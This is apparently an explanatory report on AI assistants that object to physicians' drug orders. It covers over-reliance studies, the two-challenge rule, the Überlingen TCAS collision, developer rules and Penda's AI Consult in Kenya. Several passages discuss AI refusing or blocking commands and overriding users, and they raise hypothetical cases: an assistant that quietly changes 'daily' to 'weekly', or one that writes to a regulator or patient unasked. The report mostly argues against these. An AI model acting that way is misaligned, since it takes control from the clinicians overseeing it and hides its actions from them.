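### When a wrong suggestion looks plausible

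Primary care physicians often reach the same wrong diagnosis as an AI, but the AI isn't always the reason. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) had 13 Spanish family physicians hold 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients whose conditions were hard to diagnose. In 140 of these, chosen at random, an assistant built on GPT-4o listened and displayed possible diagnoses during the conversation.

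The assistant's main suggestion was wrong in 51 of the 140 consultations where physicians could see it, and in 29 of those 51 (57%) the physician's first diagnosis was the same wrong one. The researchers also ran the assistant in the background of the other 120 consultations, where physicians couldn't see it. It was wrong in 47 of them, and physicians made the same mistake in 19 of those 47 (40%). The symptoms that misled the AI often misled the physicians too, so the 57% figure overstates how often physicians erred by relying on the assistant.

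Only the difference between the two groups can be attributed to the AI. The adjusted difference was 17 percentage points (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 36.8), so the true effect could be anything from nothing to very large. Most studies of over-reliance without this kind of comparison will overstate how often an AI leads people into error.

Overall, physicians included the correct diagnosis among their top three in 74.6% of consultations with the assistant and 62.3% without it, after adjustment. The benefit was greatest on the hardest quarter of cases (44 points), but physicians did about 8 points worse with the assistant on the easiest quarter. However, Cusacovich and colleagues measured difficulty by how badly physicians had done without AI. Some cases will have counted as hard because those physicians were unlucky, and the AI group would look better on those cases even if the AI didn't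 help. At least one author is affiliated with the company that makes the assistant.

A wrong suggestion can keep influencing physicians even when they see evidence against it. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026), physicians saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly labelled half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as not very sensitive, but the labels were meaningless. The physicians decided whether to treat each patient and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered.

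In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, whether or not they were labelled "highly sensitive". Physicians treated 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients but only 56% of the others. Afterwards they rated the drug's effectiveness at 69.5 out of 100 for the first group and 51 for the second, though the correct rating for both was 50. In the second experiment, with 118 physicians, the drug had no effect, as 70% of patients recovered with or without it. Physicians still rated its effectiveness at 67.6 for the "highly sensitive" patients and 47.2 for the others.

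The label affected which evidence physicians collected. A physician who rarely gives the drug to "less sensitive" patients sees few of them recover with it, and so has little chance to find out that the label is wrong. A physician who follows an assistant's mistaken objection also has little chance to discover the mistake, because they never see how the original order would have turned out.

Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that the physicians may have been sensible to defer to the label. The physicians knew nothing about the disease, and nobody had told them that the AI was unreliable. An earlier version of the experiment, which did not describe the classification as an AI's, found the same pattern among members of the public. People may therefore trust labels in general rather than machines in particular.

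### Setting the two opinions side by side

An assistant can also present its own opinion next to the physician's and comment on both. Everett, Bunning and colleagues tested this in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, the trial of first and second opinions mentioned in the previous section. They gave 70 US physicians up to six written cases and a version of GPT-4 with special instructions. The physician and the AI each assessed the case. The AI then made a table listing every diagnosis, who had proposed it (the physician, the AI or both), and the evidence for and against it.

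Physicians scored 85% when the AI gave its opinion first, 82% when it gave its opinion second, and 75% with conventional resources alone. The AI by itself scored about 90%, which was not significantly different from either group of physicians who used it. The 3-point difference between those two groups could be chance, because the trial was designed to detect differences of about 10 points.

In an earlier trial with the same cases, ordinary access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' scores. The side-by-side table may explain the better result in this trial, but the physicians were also more likely to have used generative AI before. Eight percent had never used it, compared with about a third in the earlier trial.

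In the part of the trial most like an objection, the AI gave its opinion after the physicians had committed to an answer. Their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps then rose in 52 cases and fell in 12.

Who gave an opinion first also affected the AI. In a sample of cases, the AI's own list included all three of the physician's diagnoses 3% of the time when it went first and 48% of the time when it had already seen the physician's answer, despite instructions to analyse the case independently. An assistant that reads a physician's order before assessing the patient may therefore miss a disagreement. Designers could have the model first predict from the record what a physician would prescribe, and only then show it the actual order.

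Physicians may agree with a machine's assessment without acting on it. Mazor, Farhat and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical Trial Notifications Triggered by Artificial Intelligence–Detected Cancer Progression*, tested emails that told oncologists about suitable drug trials when an AI judged that a patient's cancer had progressed. In 83% of survey replies, oncologists agreed that the patient was ready for a new treatment or had just changed treatment. But about 18% of the patients the AI flagged joined a trial, whether or not their oncologist was in the group that received emails. The emails did not dispute anyone's decision, and enrolment also depends on the patient. Still, asking physicians whether they agreed with an assistant's objections won't show a hospital whether they changed any orders.

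### Why people reject good advice and follow bad advice

Researchers explain these results in three main ways. **Advice discounting** means giving an adviser's opinion less weight than one's own, whoever the adviser is. Researchers often attribute this to people knowing all their own reasons but only some of the adviser's. **Algorithm aversion** means giving a machine less weight than an equally good human adviser, especially after seeing it make a mistake. **Automation bias** means following a machine against one's own evidence, which is the opposite error.

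The tendency to discount advice best explains Berger's averages. The researchers compared each person who answered a question and then received AI advice with a second person who answered the same question without seeing anyone else's answer. When the first person was wrong and the AI was right, the second person sided with the AI 71% of the time, while the first switched to the AI's answer 34% of the time. The second person also sided with a wrong AI more often (53%, compared with 20%). So people who had already answered tended to keep their answers, right or wrong, which they could do without any special distrust of machines. But in the cases where the AI was right, the first person had got the question wrong, so they may also have been less able than average.

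Experts may have good reason to discount some advice. Sivaraman, Mason and colleagues (2026), in *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, point out that decision support tends to be most accurate in straightforward cases, where experts need it least, and often flags problems they already know about. They suggest that a system offer information that helps an expert think, such as an unusual feature of the case or what colleagues have done in similar ones, instead of an answer to accept or reject. When 25 physicians thought aloud about sepsis cases, such cues helped them resolve contradictions or consider alternatives. The study examined how physicians reasoned, so it can't establish whether patients would benefit.

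The evidence for algorithm aversion is weaker. The clearest test gives people identical advice and varies only whether it is attributed to a person or a machine. In the radiology experiment mentioned earlier, the AI label did not make radiologists rely on the advice any less. Festor and colleagues cite earlier work in which advice from an AI had more influence than advice from a person.

Some results do suggest that people become less receptive to a machine's advice after rejecting it. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) had people estimate probabilities before and after seeing an AI's recommendation. Sometimes the AI contradicted a belief that a person held with at least 90% confidence, and the person barely changed their estimate. After this happened, people changed their estimate on the next task only 10.7% of the time, compared with 22.0% otherwise. If the earlier disagreement caused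 this difference, an assistant could lose credibility by raising an objection that the physician finds absurd, even if the objection is correct. But people who generally ignore advice would produce the same pattern, since they would account for a disproportionate share of the cases where someone barely changed their estimate.

People may also resist a machine because its message is unwelcome. In an experiment reported in *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), people judged whether statements were truthful after seeing an AI's verdict. When a low-accuracy AI called a statement deceptive, people rated it about 22 points more truthful than the AI did. When the same AI called a statement truthful, they rated it only about 8 points less truthful than the AI did. The more confident the accusation, the further people's ratings were from the AI's, though part of that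 is unavoidable because an extreme verdict leaves more room to disagree. An assistant that objects to a physician's decision is also accusing the physician of a mistake, even if a small one, so it might be less persuasive if it sounds very sure of itself.

Automation bias fits the studies in which people had no firm view of their own. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments in which 3,132 people answered hard questions, chosen because the AI got them wrong, and could always decline to answer. People with access to the AI almost stopped saying "I don't know". They were correct about a third as often as people without it, yet nearly twice as confident. Rewarding correct answers and penalising wrong ones reduced the problem but didn't remove it. The physicians in Vinas and colleagues' experiments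 also had only the AI's labels to base a judgement on at first.

Whether a person has already committed to an answer seems to explain much of the apparent conflict. People tend to take the machine's answer unless they already have their own, which they tend to keep. If so, designers of an assistant that objects to completed orders should worry more about physicians ignoring correct objections than about physicians following wrong ones.

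The dermatology study described in the section on wording is an exception to this pattern. Physicians had already answered, but they often gave up a correct answer when the AI's sources seemed to support a wrong one. This suggests that plausible evidence can overcome a person's attachment to their own view.

### Robots and devil's advocates

Outside medicine, researchers have done more work on how to build machines that object than on whether people listen to them. *Rebellion and Disobedience as Useful Tools in Human-Robot Interaction Research* (2022) describes a handheld robot that helps its user lay coloured tiles in a pattern. If the user moves it to pick up a black tile when the pattern needs no more black ones, the robot refuses and suggests a specific alternative by pointing to the red tiles. However, the user has little reason to argue about the colour of a tile.

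*When Robots Say No* (2025) compares ways for a robot to decide when to refuse an unsafe command. In simulation, a robot that always obeyed acted unsafely 70.2% of the time. A simple rule that refused risky commands reduced this to 25.8%, and 91% of its refusals were justified. A trained system reduced it to 0.5%, but refused nearly twice as often as the simple rule, and only 78% of its refusals were justified. The researchers also asked 54 people, mostly aged 18 to 24, to read about robots that obeyed, refused with concern for the people involved, or refused and proposed something safer, and to rate how appropriate and trustworthy the robots were. The participants had given no commands of their own, so the study can't show whether a refusal would have changed their minds.

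Better evidence comes from groups. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) gave 138 groups of three people a hiring decision. Each member held some private information, and the group could identify the best candidate only by pooling it. In two-thirds of the groups, an AI that did not know which candidate was best summarised the discussion, prompted quiet members, and argued for an alternative when the group seemed to be agreeing too quickly.

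With the AI, 56.5% of groups chose the right candidate, compared with 32.6% without it. The result was the same whether the AI wrote to the whole group or privately to each member. A machine can apparently improve a decision by making people examine it, even if the machine doesn't have the answer. An assistant that lacks part of the patient's record may therefore still help.

The experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from disagreement, because the AI did three things at once. A group also counted as correct only if all three members voted for the best candidate. Groups with the AI were much more likely to vote unanimously, so some of the improvement may have come from better coordination instead of better judgment.

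The members of those groups were equals, and an AI devil's advocate seems to achieve less when a group has seniors and juniors. In *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025), one junior felt less alone once the AI had also disagreed with the group. But juniors described its effect on decisions as subtle, and one thought it wasn't worth the effort if the outcome stayed the same. In the experiment by Lee and colleagues, groups also mostly chose what the seniors preferred. However, their tasks had no right answer, so the seniors had less reason to change their minds than Córdova's groups did.

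### Skill, confidence and rank

Senior people may reject a machine's advice because they are more skilled, because they are more confident, or because their position makes them unused to being corrected. Greater skill is often a good reason. If a physician rarely makes mistakes, a larger share of the objections they receive will be wrong, as happened to the ear professors, so a lower acceptance rate among seniors isn't a problem in itself.

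Skill does not fully account for the difference. Even when the AI was right, the professors adopted its view less often than senior residents did, though there were only three professors and their results may not be typical. Berger and colleagues grouped people by their accuracy without AI and found no systematic differences between the groups in how well they judged advice or how reluctant they were to take it. If skill alone determined how people respond, the less accurate people should have been more willing to take advice.

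Confidence in one's own expertise seems to have its own effect on whether people accept an AI's advice. In the experiment on financial decisions described earlier, Wolczynski and colleagues found that when the AI always gave advice, people who rated their own expertise highly accepted it about half as often as everyone else. However, every question had two good answers, and if a participant had already chosen one, the AI recommended the other, so ignoring it did no harm. After the researchers adjusted for this, for how sure people were of their first answer, and for a few other factors, the self-described experts' odds of accepting the advice were still only about a third of everyone else's. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) similarly warns that people who overestimate their own competence may rely on AI too little when it could help them.

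Wolczynski and colleagues attribute part of the effect to the effort of repeatedly comparing a machine's view with one's own. A confident person has an opinion about every case, and so has to reconcile each piece of advice with that opinion. That would explain why self-described experts became less receptive as the session went on, although the AI never gave bad advice. Fatigue from weighing an assistant's messages, rather than offense at them, may also be why a senior physician stops reading them late in a shift.

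The effect of rank is hard to isolate because, in a hospital, higher rank usually comes with more skill and confidence. In Festor and colleagues' simulation, junior and senior physicians stopped unsafe recommendations about equally often (79% and 83%). Juniors asked for a second opinion much more often (70% of the time, compared with 28% for seniors), although seniors also have fewer people to ask. So rank may affect what physicians do when they are unsure more than whether they notice bad advice.

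Measuring the effect of status alone requires assigning it at random. Lee and colleagues did this with senior and junior roles, and the seniors usually got their way. But the seniors outnumbered the junior three to one and had all been told to prefer the safe option, so their success may have had little to do with rank. A better test would give equally skilled clinicians different roles and have an AI make the same correct objection to each.

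## What the assistant should do after it is overruled

Suppose the physician reads the warning about daily methotrexate and confirms the order without giving a reason. The table lists the assistant's possible responses, from mildest to most forceful.

| Response | What happens to the order | Who can still let it through |
|---|---|---|
| Comply and record the concern | It goes ahead, and the record shows the warning and the override | The physician |
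| Repeat once with new evidence | It goes ahead unless the new evidence, such as a falling white cell count, changes the physician's mind | The physician |
| Require a reason | It waits until the physician enters one | The physician, after answering |
| Seek a second person | A pharmacist reviews it | Whoever the hospital's rules name |
| Decline to take part | The assistant doesn't send it | The physician, by another route |
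| Block | It stops, whichever route the physician uses | Only someone with authority to release it |

If the assistant is the only way for a physician to send an order to the pharmacy, declining to send it has the same effect as blocking it.

Some of the milder responses achieve little unless designers design them carefully. The New York clinic records showed that repeating the same message is nearly useless. Requiring a reason fails if the physician can pick the default option from a menu, as physicians in Alabama did, so the assistant should instead ask for a fact that someone can check, such as the diagnosis.

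An override should also make the assistant less sure of itself, because a physician who considers a warning is more likely to override a mistaken one. With *p*, *a* and *b* as in the threshold rule for interruptions, the chance of an error after an override is

*p′* = *p*(1 − *a*) / [*p*(1 − *a*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *b*)]

In the original example, physicians who receive a warning correct 60% of wrong orders (*a*) and wrongly change 10% of correct ones (*b*), so they override 40% of correct warnings and 90% of false ones. An assistant that put the chance of an error at 27% should lower it to about 14% after an override. If physicians heed only 20% of correct warnings, the assistant should lower it only to 25%, because an override by someone who dismisses almost every warning is weak evidence that the order was right.

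This affects how often the assistant should involve a second person. Suppose a pharmacist would catch 60% of the remaining errors without changing any correct orders, and the time both people spend counts as 5 units of harm. If a missed error still counts as 100 units, asking the pharmacist is worthwhile when the assistant is at least 8% sure of an error after the override, which corresponds to about 17% before it. The threshold for the first warning was about 5%, so for many concerns the assistant should object once without involving a second person.

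### The two-challenge rule

Hospitals teach staff the *two-challenge rule* for concerns that go unanswered. As AHRQ describes it, someone who thinks a patient may come to harm must voice the concern at least twice if the other person ignores it. The person challenged must acknowledge the concern. If the outcome is still unacceptable, the staff member goes to a supervisor and, if necessary, further up the chain of command, and tells the whole team that they have asked for outside input. AHRQ advises reserving the rule for situations with a high risk of harm.

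In AHRQ's example, Matt, a dietary worker, brings a regular meal to a woman whose aide, Judy, says she needs soft food. Matt replies that the menu card says "regular diet". Judy then explains that the woman has just had a molar out at the dentist and that the nurse said to give her soft food, and Matt takes the tray to his supervisor. In her second challenge, Judy told Matt something he didn't know, and the menu card was out of date. An assistant that knows a patient only through the record will sometimes rely on outdated information too.

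The rule came from aviation. According to CRICO, a US malpractice insurer, a co-pilot who still has a safety concern after the second challenge may take over the controls, whereas a clinician should get help from a third party. One likely reason is that a nurse can't take over an operation from a surgeon the way a co-pilot can take over flying the plane. CRICO also warns that the rule doesn't suit moments too urgent for discussion, such as when a trainee is about to cut a vital structure. For an essential safety breach, AHRQ says any team member should be able to "stop the line", which halts the process immediately.

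An assistant could follow most of the health-care rule without taking over the decision. It could object, object again if it has something to add, and then refer the disagreement to a pharmacist the hospital has named in advance, telling the physician it has done so. A hospital might also let it briefly hold the methotrexate until the pharmacist has reviewed the order. A hold would suit a tablet order, which can usually wait an hour, but not an injection for a patient in cardiac arrest.

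The duty to acknowledge a concern is harder to build into software, because requiring a physician to click a button doesn't ensure that they have thought about the concern. Requiring a diagnosis is better because the answer has to address the concern. The assistant should also acknowledge any new fact in the physician's answer.

The person who receives an escalated concern may also face an authority gradient. A junior pharmacist who receives the assistant's concern has to challenge the same senior physician and, unlike the assistant, has a career that could suffer for it. The hospital therefore needs to decide beforehand what the pharmacist may do, such as keep the order on hold until the physician calls back, and which senior person to contact if the two still disagree.

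### A machine warning that outranks a person

Aviation gives one kind of machine warning priority over a human authority. The Traffic Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) exchanges signals with nearby aircraft and calculates when each will be closest. At high altitude, it alerts the pilots 48 seconds before that point. At 35 seconds, it issues a *resolution advisory*, an instruction such as "climb" or "descend". If both aircraft have TCAS, the two systems coordinate their instructions so that one crew climbs while the other descends.

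On 1 July 2002, a Tupolev passenger jet and a DHL cargo Boeing were on course to collide at 36,000 feet over Überlingen, in southern Germany. According to *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*, from the US Federal Aviation Administration, a controller in Zurich who was working alone at two screens ten feet apart noticed the conflict late and told the Tupolev to descend. Seven seconds later, the planes' automatic collision-avoidance system, TCAS, issued commands for the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend.

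The Boeing's crew obeyed TCAS and descended. On the Tupolev, a co-pilot with no assigned duties on the flight pointed out that TCAS was instructing them to climb. The commander answered that the controller was guiding them down. The co-pilot questioned the descent again, and five seconds before the collision said once more, "It says 'climb'." All 71 people on the two aircraft died.

The co-pilot had spoken up more often than the two-challenge rule requires. But only 36 seconds passed between the conflicting instructions and the collision, so there was no time to find a third party.

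Both crews had followed their training. The Tupolev's manual treated the controller's instructions as the most important protection against a collision, while the Boeing's operator had taught crews to follow TCAS. Germany's accident investigators, the BFU, found that the international rules were also unclear. One of the main documents left pilots free to use their "best judgement and full authority" in a traffic conflict. But ICAO, the UN's aviation agency, pointed out in a letter to member states the month after the accident that it had already told pilots, in its 1997 training objectives, to follow the TCAS advisory over the controller. A rule in a training document evidently wasn't enough while better-known documents left the question open.

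ICAO proposed clearer rules in October 2002. Its council adopted them in March 2003, and they took effect that November. The current British version, the UK CAA's *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)*, requires pilots to follow an advisory even if it conflicts with a controller's instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. They must never manoeuvre in the direction opposite to the advisory. When a pilot reports an advisory, the controller must not try to change the aircraft's flight path until the pilot reports that the conflict is over. ICAO also gives stall, windshear and ground-proximity warnings precedence over TCAS.

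### Why TCAS can have this authority

According to the BFU, a pilot who receives an advisory has "no better basis for his decision than TCAS can give". The controller at Überlingen had no better basis either. His radar picture refreshed every 12 seconds, too slowly for him to see that the Boeing was descending, and he told the Tupolev's crew that the other aircraft was on their right when it was on their left.

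An advisory also works only if both crews follow it. Because the Tupolev's crew did not, the Boeing's correct response added to the danger. TCAS can reverse its advice in some encounters, but not in this one, because neither aircraft had got more than 100 feet clear of the other in the new direction. Following a needless advisory causes little disruption, since according to manuals of the time a typical one would move an aircraft only 300 to 500 feet from its assigned altitude.

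However, a critic in FlightGlobal, an aviation news outlet, disputed this priority, objecting that a compulsory manoeuvre must be known to work and that the TCAS algorithms fail in some conflicts between several aircraft. The controller's mistake about the Boeing's position may have led the Tupolev's crew to think there was a third aircraft, which would have given them a reason to doubt the advice. The BFU answers that pilots have no time to investigate such doubts, and that consulting the controller would defeat the purpose of a last line of defence. This is probably right on average, but it means crews will sometimes have to follow a bad advisory.

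People don't always follow a clear rule. *Assessment of Pilot Compliance with TCAS RA Using Radar Data* summarises a study by EUROCONTROL, Europe's air traffic organisation, of 1,176 advisories over one year. Eight seconds after the advisory, pilots had achieved the required vertical speed in 38% or 55% of cases, depending on the assessment method. The methods differ far more on how often pilots went in the opposite direction (34% or 1%), so the number of dangerous responses is unclear. Most of the advisories were instructions to level off, according to FlightGlobal's report on an earlier version of the study. When the instruction was to climb or descend, as at Überlingen, compliance never exceeded 30%.

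A general assistant that reads drug orders has few of these advantages. The physician may know something the assistant doesn't, such as yesterday's biopsy result. There are usually minutes or hours to ask someone, and wrongly stopping a cancer drug does more harm than a 500-foot detour. TCAS also deals with one hazard, which engineers can define and test, while an assistant may comment on thousands of kinds of error and be much more reliable about some than others.

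A hospital can still let a single check block orders. ISMP's block on daily methotrexate, for example, covers one drug and one dosing frequency. The hospital can test how often the block stops sound orders and how long those orders take to clear. If an assistant proves equally reliable on another specific error, the hospital could change that check from a warning to a block and keep the assistant's other objections as advice.

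### What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models

A hospital that builds on a commercial model also takes on the developer's rules about disagreement. *Enterprise Sycophancy* (2026) quotes the February 2025 version of OpenAI's published rules, the Model Spec, under which the assistant "may politely push back" if a request conflicts with established principles or the user's best interests. In a hospital the user is the physician, so a concern for the patient has to come under "established principles".

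OpenAI ranks instructions in a *chain of command*, with its own rules first, then those of the developer who builds a product on the model, then the user's. The company says this "prioritizes user and developer control" within set boundaries. *Our approach to the Model Spec* gives the example of a user who asks for help making a bomb, where the model should put the safety boundary first. A disputed prescription is far less extreme, so the physician's decision would normally stand.

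The ranking gives a hospital some control, however. If the hospital writes the product's instructions, it ranks above the physician and could tell the model to notify the pharmacist after certain overrides. A physician who typed "don't bother the pharmacist" should not be able to cancel that instruction. Since models sometimes yield to senior users, having the ordering software send the notice would be safer.

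Anthropic's constitution allows Claude both to object and to decline. Mowshowitz quotes a passage on how to decline in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*. Claude need not give its reasons, but it should be open about not helping, as a "transparent conscientious objector within the conversation". If it helps, it must not secretly do a worse job while implying that it is doing its best.

The ban on secret resistance matters most for an assistant that handles orders. It rules out an option not listed in the table, in which the assistant appears to comply but quietly changes "daily" to "weekly" or delays the order. If the patient did have a lymphoma, nobody would know why the treatment wasn't working. The permission to withhold reasons suits a hospital less well, because a physician who gets an unexplained refusal can't tell whether to correct the order or supply a missing diagnosis.

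None of these passages encourages a model to take a dispute to outsiders. Anthropic's wording keeps the objection within the conversation. OpenAI wants models to act on a user's behalf while "carefully controlling real-world side effects", and an unrequested message to a regulator would be a large side effect. Contacting a pharmacist whom the hospital has designated is different, because the hospital has authorised the contact. An assistant that wrote to a regulator on its own initiative would be disclosing a patient's records based on an objection that might result from a missing biopsy report.

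The patient is a harder case because the patient has the most at stake. AHRQ includes patients and families among those who may use the two-challenge rule. But in *Avoiding the AI 'Off-Switch'*, a British report on how decision support affects clinicians, Lawton, Porter and Habli (2025) recommend letting the clinician decide whether to mention that AI informed a decision, partly because a disagreement could worry the patient. An assistant that told the patient about its objection would take that choice away from the clinician. The hospital could instead have the pharmacist decide whether the patient needs to know.

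### Intelligent disobedience and the final say

Mirsky's model for an artificial teammate that goes beyond objecting is the guide dog. If a blind handler tells the dog to go forward and a car is coming, the dog refuses to move. Mirsky calls this *intelligent disobedience*. In a framework she developed with Peter Stone, a machine capable of it would

1. keep a standing goal, such as the handler's safety;
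2. interpret what the handler wants at the moment;
3. infer how the handler plans to achieve it;
4. check whether the plan conflicts with either goal;
5. if it does, suggest an alternative, ask for clarification or, as a last resort, override the command.

The third step lets the machine object early. A guide robot could recognise that the next turn its handler requests is safe but leads towards a crossing the handler can't manage. It could then propose another route to the same destination, and might never have to refuse a request.

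This argument works well for the dog because the dog can see the car and the handler can't, and because standing still is safe. In the methotrexate case, the physician can read the same record as the assistant and may know more, and withholding a cancer drug is not safe.

Mirsky is cautious about medicine. Her example of medical software alerts a physician to a dose that seems wrong, so it objects but does not disobey. She considers disobedience riskier in fields such as surgery and mental health, which lack the clear rules and quick feedback of navigation. She also wants clearly defined limits, with human designers keeping ultimate control. She warns that people could get around a system's safeguards by exploiting its ability to disobey.

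Mirsky goes too far in one example, where a grammar checker corrects a critical error in a legal document even after the user has dismissed the suggestion. This helps if the error is a typo, but the lawyer may have chosen the odd wording deliberately, and the program would then be overruling them on a point they had just considered. The example also conflicts with her own description of software at that level of autonomy, which leaves the user to accept or reject each correction.

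Many clinicians and patients want a person to make the final decision. Drogt, Jongsma and colleagues (2026), in *Ethically aligning a cardiovascular AI-DSS to exclude coronary artery disease*, interviewed 11 heart specialists and 20 patients in the Netherlands about a tool that identifies people unlikely to have heart disease. Ten of the specialists and 11 of the patients thought the clinician should stay fully responsible for the decision. One specialist said that strict directives, such as always acting on a score above 6, would be "tying the hands of the cardiologist", and that the cardiologist could then no longer be responsible. The interviews took place in 2020 and 2021, before most people had used a language model, so opinions may have changed.

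One reason to leave the final say with a person is that an assistant can be wrong in ways nobody has anticipated, and a person who can still say no limits the damage. Another is that a physician can explain the decision to the patient and can lose their licence over it. But people also misuse the final say. Drogt and colleagues point out that clinicians may follow their own judgement at the patient's expense, and some of the specialists they interviewed would trust the tool if it confirmed what they already thought.

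The two positions differ less than they seem to, because people also decide what the machine does. *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2025) argues that appropriate behaviour depends on the relationship, so a boss may give an employee orders but not the reverse. It adds that dealings with an AI involve a third party, the company that provides it. When software blocks an order, the people who wrote and approved the rule are overruling the physician without having seen the patient. ICAO's council also overruled pilots and controllers, but openly, for one hazard, and after investigators had examined what went wrong.

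This suggests that a block is acceptable if a named hospital committee is willing to answer for the sound orders it delays as well as the wrong ones it stops, because accountable people then still hold the final decision. Nobody has made that commitment for a block the assistant invents on the spot.

### What a logged warning does to liability

In aviation, some responsibility shifts along with authority. Under the UK CAA rule, once a pilot departs from the controller's instructions to follow an advisory, the controller is no longer responsible for separating that aircraft from others affected by the manoeuvre. The controller becomes responsible again when the pilot returns to the original clearance.

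British clinicians have no such relief. Lawton and colleagues conclude that a clinician is likely to be liable for harm whether they accept or reject an AI's recommendation. If they reject it and the patient comes to harm, they will have to justify that choice when a lawyer questions it. If they accept it and it was wrong, they are unlikely to get the developer to share the liability, because UK product liability law dates from 1987 and fits AI badly. The EU has reformed the directive behind that law, but the changes don't apply in the UK. Lawton and colleagues call the clinician a "liability sink", by analogy with the heat sink that draws heat away from other components. Other countries' courts may treat these cases differently.

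A logged objection probably puts the physician in a weaker position than an ordinary recommendation does, because it is a timestamped warning about the specific harm that the physician's own order might cause. A physician who overrides it and turns out to be wrong can't claim that there was no warning.

Lawton and colleagues think an AI's advice is seldom obviously wrong, so clinicians may feel pushed to protect themselves by accepting a plan that they consider worse for the patient but easier to defend. Their evidence comes from simulated consultations about diabetes and childbirth, in which working clinicians saw actors playing patients and used different versions of a mock AI. When asked who would be liable, several clinicians answered "me". One said she would not risk her medical registration for the model's statistics. These interviews show that clinicians feel exposed to liability,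 but the study did not compare logged with unlogged advice, so how much a log changes their decisions remains unknown.

Even a moderate effect would change when the assistant should interrupt. In the version of the earlier example where spoiling a sound order does as much harm as missing an error, the assistant should interrupt when it is about 16% sure that an order is wrong. If fear of the log doubled the share of sound orders that physicians spoil, from 10% to 20%, that threshold would rise to about 26%. If the log also led physicians to correct 70% of wrong orders instead of 60%, the threshold would still be about 23%. The assistant should therefore raise fewer objections in a hospital that logs all of them.

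Lawton and colleagues propose that AI tools provide information but no recommendations until product liability law changes. This conflicts with the sepsis experiment described earlier, in which naming a treatment worked better than listing what to avoid. When it objects, the assistant can partly avoid this conflict by asking for either a cancer diagnosis or a change to weekly dosing, because an oncologist can supply the diagnosis without changing their plan.

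The log should include the physician's reason for overriding a warning. An entry of only "warning overridden" looks like negligence, even if the override was correct. Adding a few words, such as "patient has a lymphoma", gives the physician evidence in their favour. The log should also show which records the assistant had read and how often its warnings of that type have been right. If a court learned that 73% of similar warnings were false, it would more easily understand why a careful physician ignored one, and it might ask why the hospital kept sending them.

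## AI Consult, an error checker tested in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see a clinical officer, who is not a physician but can diagnose and prescribe independently after three years of training and a year's internship. AI Consult, Penda's language-model assistant, checks clinical officers' work during the visit. Researchers have studied it in tens of thousands of real visits, and this work is one of the few tests of a language model's objections in ordinary care.

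Penda already had some success with simpler software. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports that adherence to national guidelines rose from about 40% to over 90% within a year after Penda introduced automatic reminders, alongside other efforts to improve quality. But the reminders covered only some common conditions, because someone had to write a decision tree for each one.

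### The version clinicians had to ask

Penda released the first version of AI Consult in February 2024. A clinician who wanted a second opinion pressed a button, chose a type of feedback and read the reply from OpenAI's GPT-4o. Obong’o, Njenga and colleagues (2026) found in *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* that use rose from 4% to 47% of visits in eight months. Clinicians preferred short replies, choosing the one-paragraph summary for 61% of requests and the longest version for 15%. Some didn't press the button when a case looked familiar. This is a serious weakness in an error checker, because people who have missed something often don't know they need help.

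Clinicians liked the replies but often didn't act on them. They gave a thumbs-up to 99.5% of the replies they rated. But in *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), independent physicians reviewed 1,469 consultations and found that clinicians had changed nothing in response to the AI in 62% of them.

The physicians in the review saw a safety concern in 547 of the clinicians' initial notes, and AI Consult helped remove or reduce the risk in 118 of these (22%). Clinicians also adopted, at least partly, 67 of the 115 replies that contained harmful advice (58%). The gap may mostly reflect people's tendency to keep their own answers, rather than a preference for bad advice. When the researchers looked again at the cases rated as major concerns, most involved omissions, such as endorsing a wrong treatment the clinician had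 already chosen. A clinician can "adopt" that advice by doing nothing, whereas adopting good advice usually means changing the plan.

Penda's own team had earlier reviewed 99 replies and found none harmful. If 7.8% of replies were harmful, as the independent physicians judged, the chance of finding none in a random sample of 99 would be about 0.03%. The two groups probably applied different standards or saw different kinds of reply. The independent physicians reviewed only the longest kind.

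### Checking every visit

The second version, introduced in January 2025, runs automatically rather than on request. Whenever a clinician finishes a key part of the record, such as the diagnosis or the medication, and moves on, the software sends the record so far to GPT-4o. The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action. Green appears as a tick. Yellow appears as a bell that the clinician can open or ignore. Red appears as an alert that interrupts the clinician, who has to acknowledge it but can then override it.

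Penda changed the design several times during testing and the first month of use.

| Problem | Change |
|---|---|
| Checks ran when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy. By then the clinician had often explained the plan and found it awkward to take back. | Checks run when the clinician leaves each part of the record. |
| Acknowledging a red alert started a check of the next, half-written section, which could produce another red alert. | Acknowledging an alert no longer starts a check. |
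| Red alerts appeared for details that the clinics don't routinely collect, such as a child's blood pressure. | Penda relaxed the criteria for missing history but kept red for missing vital signs that matter. |
| Only red alerts appeared, so clinicians never saw less serious concerns. | Penda added the yellow bell. |
| Clinicians waited in case an alert was on its way. | Penda added the green tick. |
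| Replies slowed down when many clinicians used the system at once. | Penda rewrote the code, and replies took under three seconds on average. |

Penda chose GPT-4o partly for its speed, judging that a fast reply mattered more than the better answers a slower reasoning model might give. This makes sense because the objection has to reach the clinician before they explain the plan to the patient.

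Penda set the thresholds by describing each colour in the prompt and giving the model examples. This let the team correct bad alerts quickly, but it means a red alert doesn't correspond to a known probability of error, which the threshold rule for interruptions would require.

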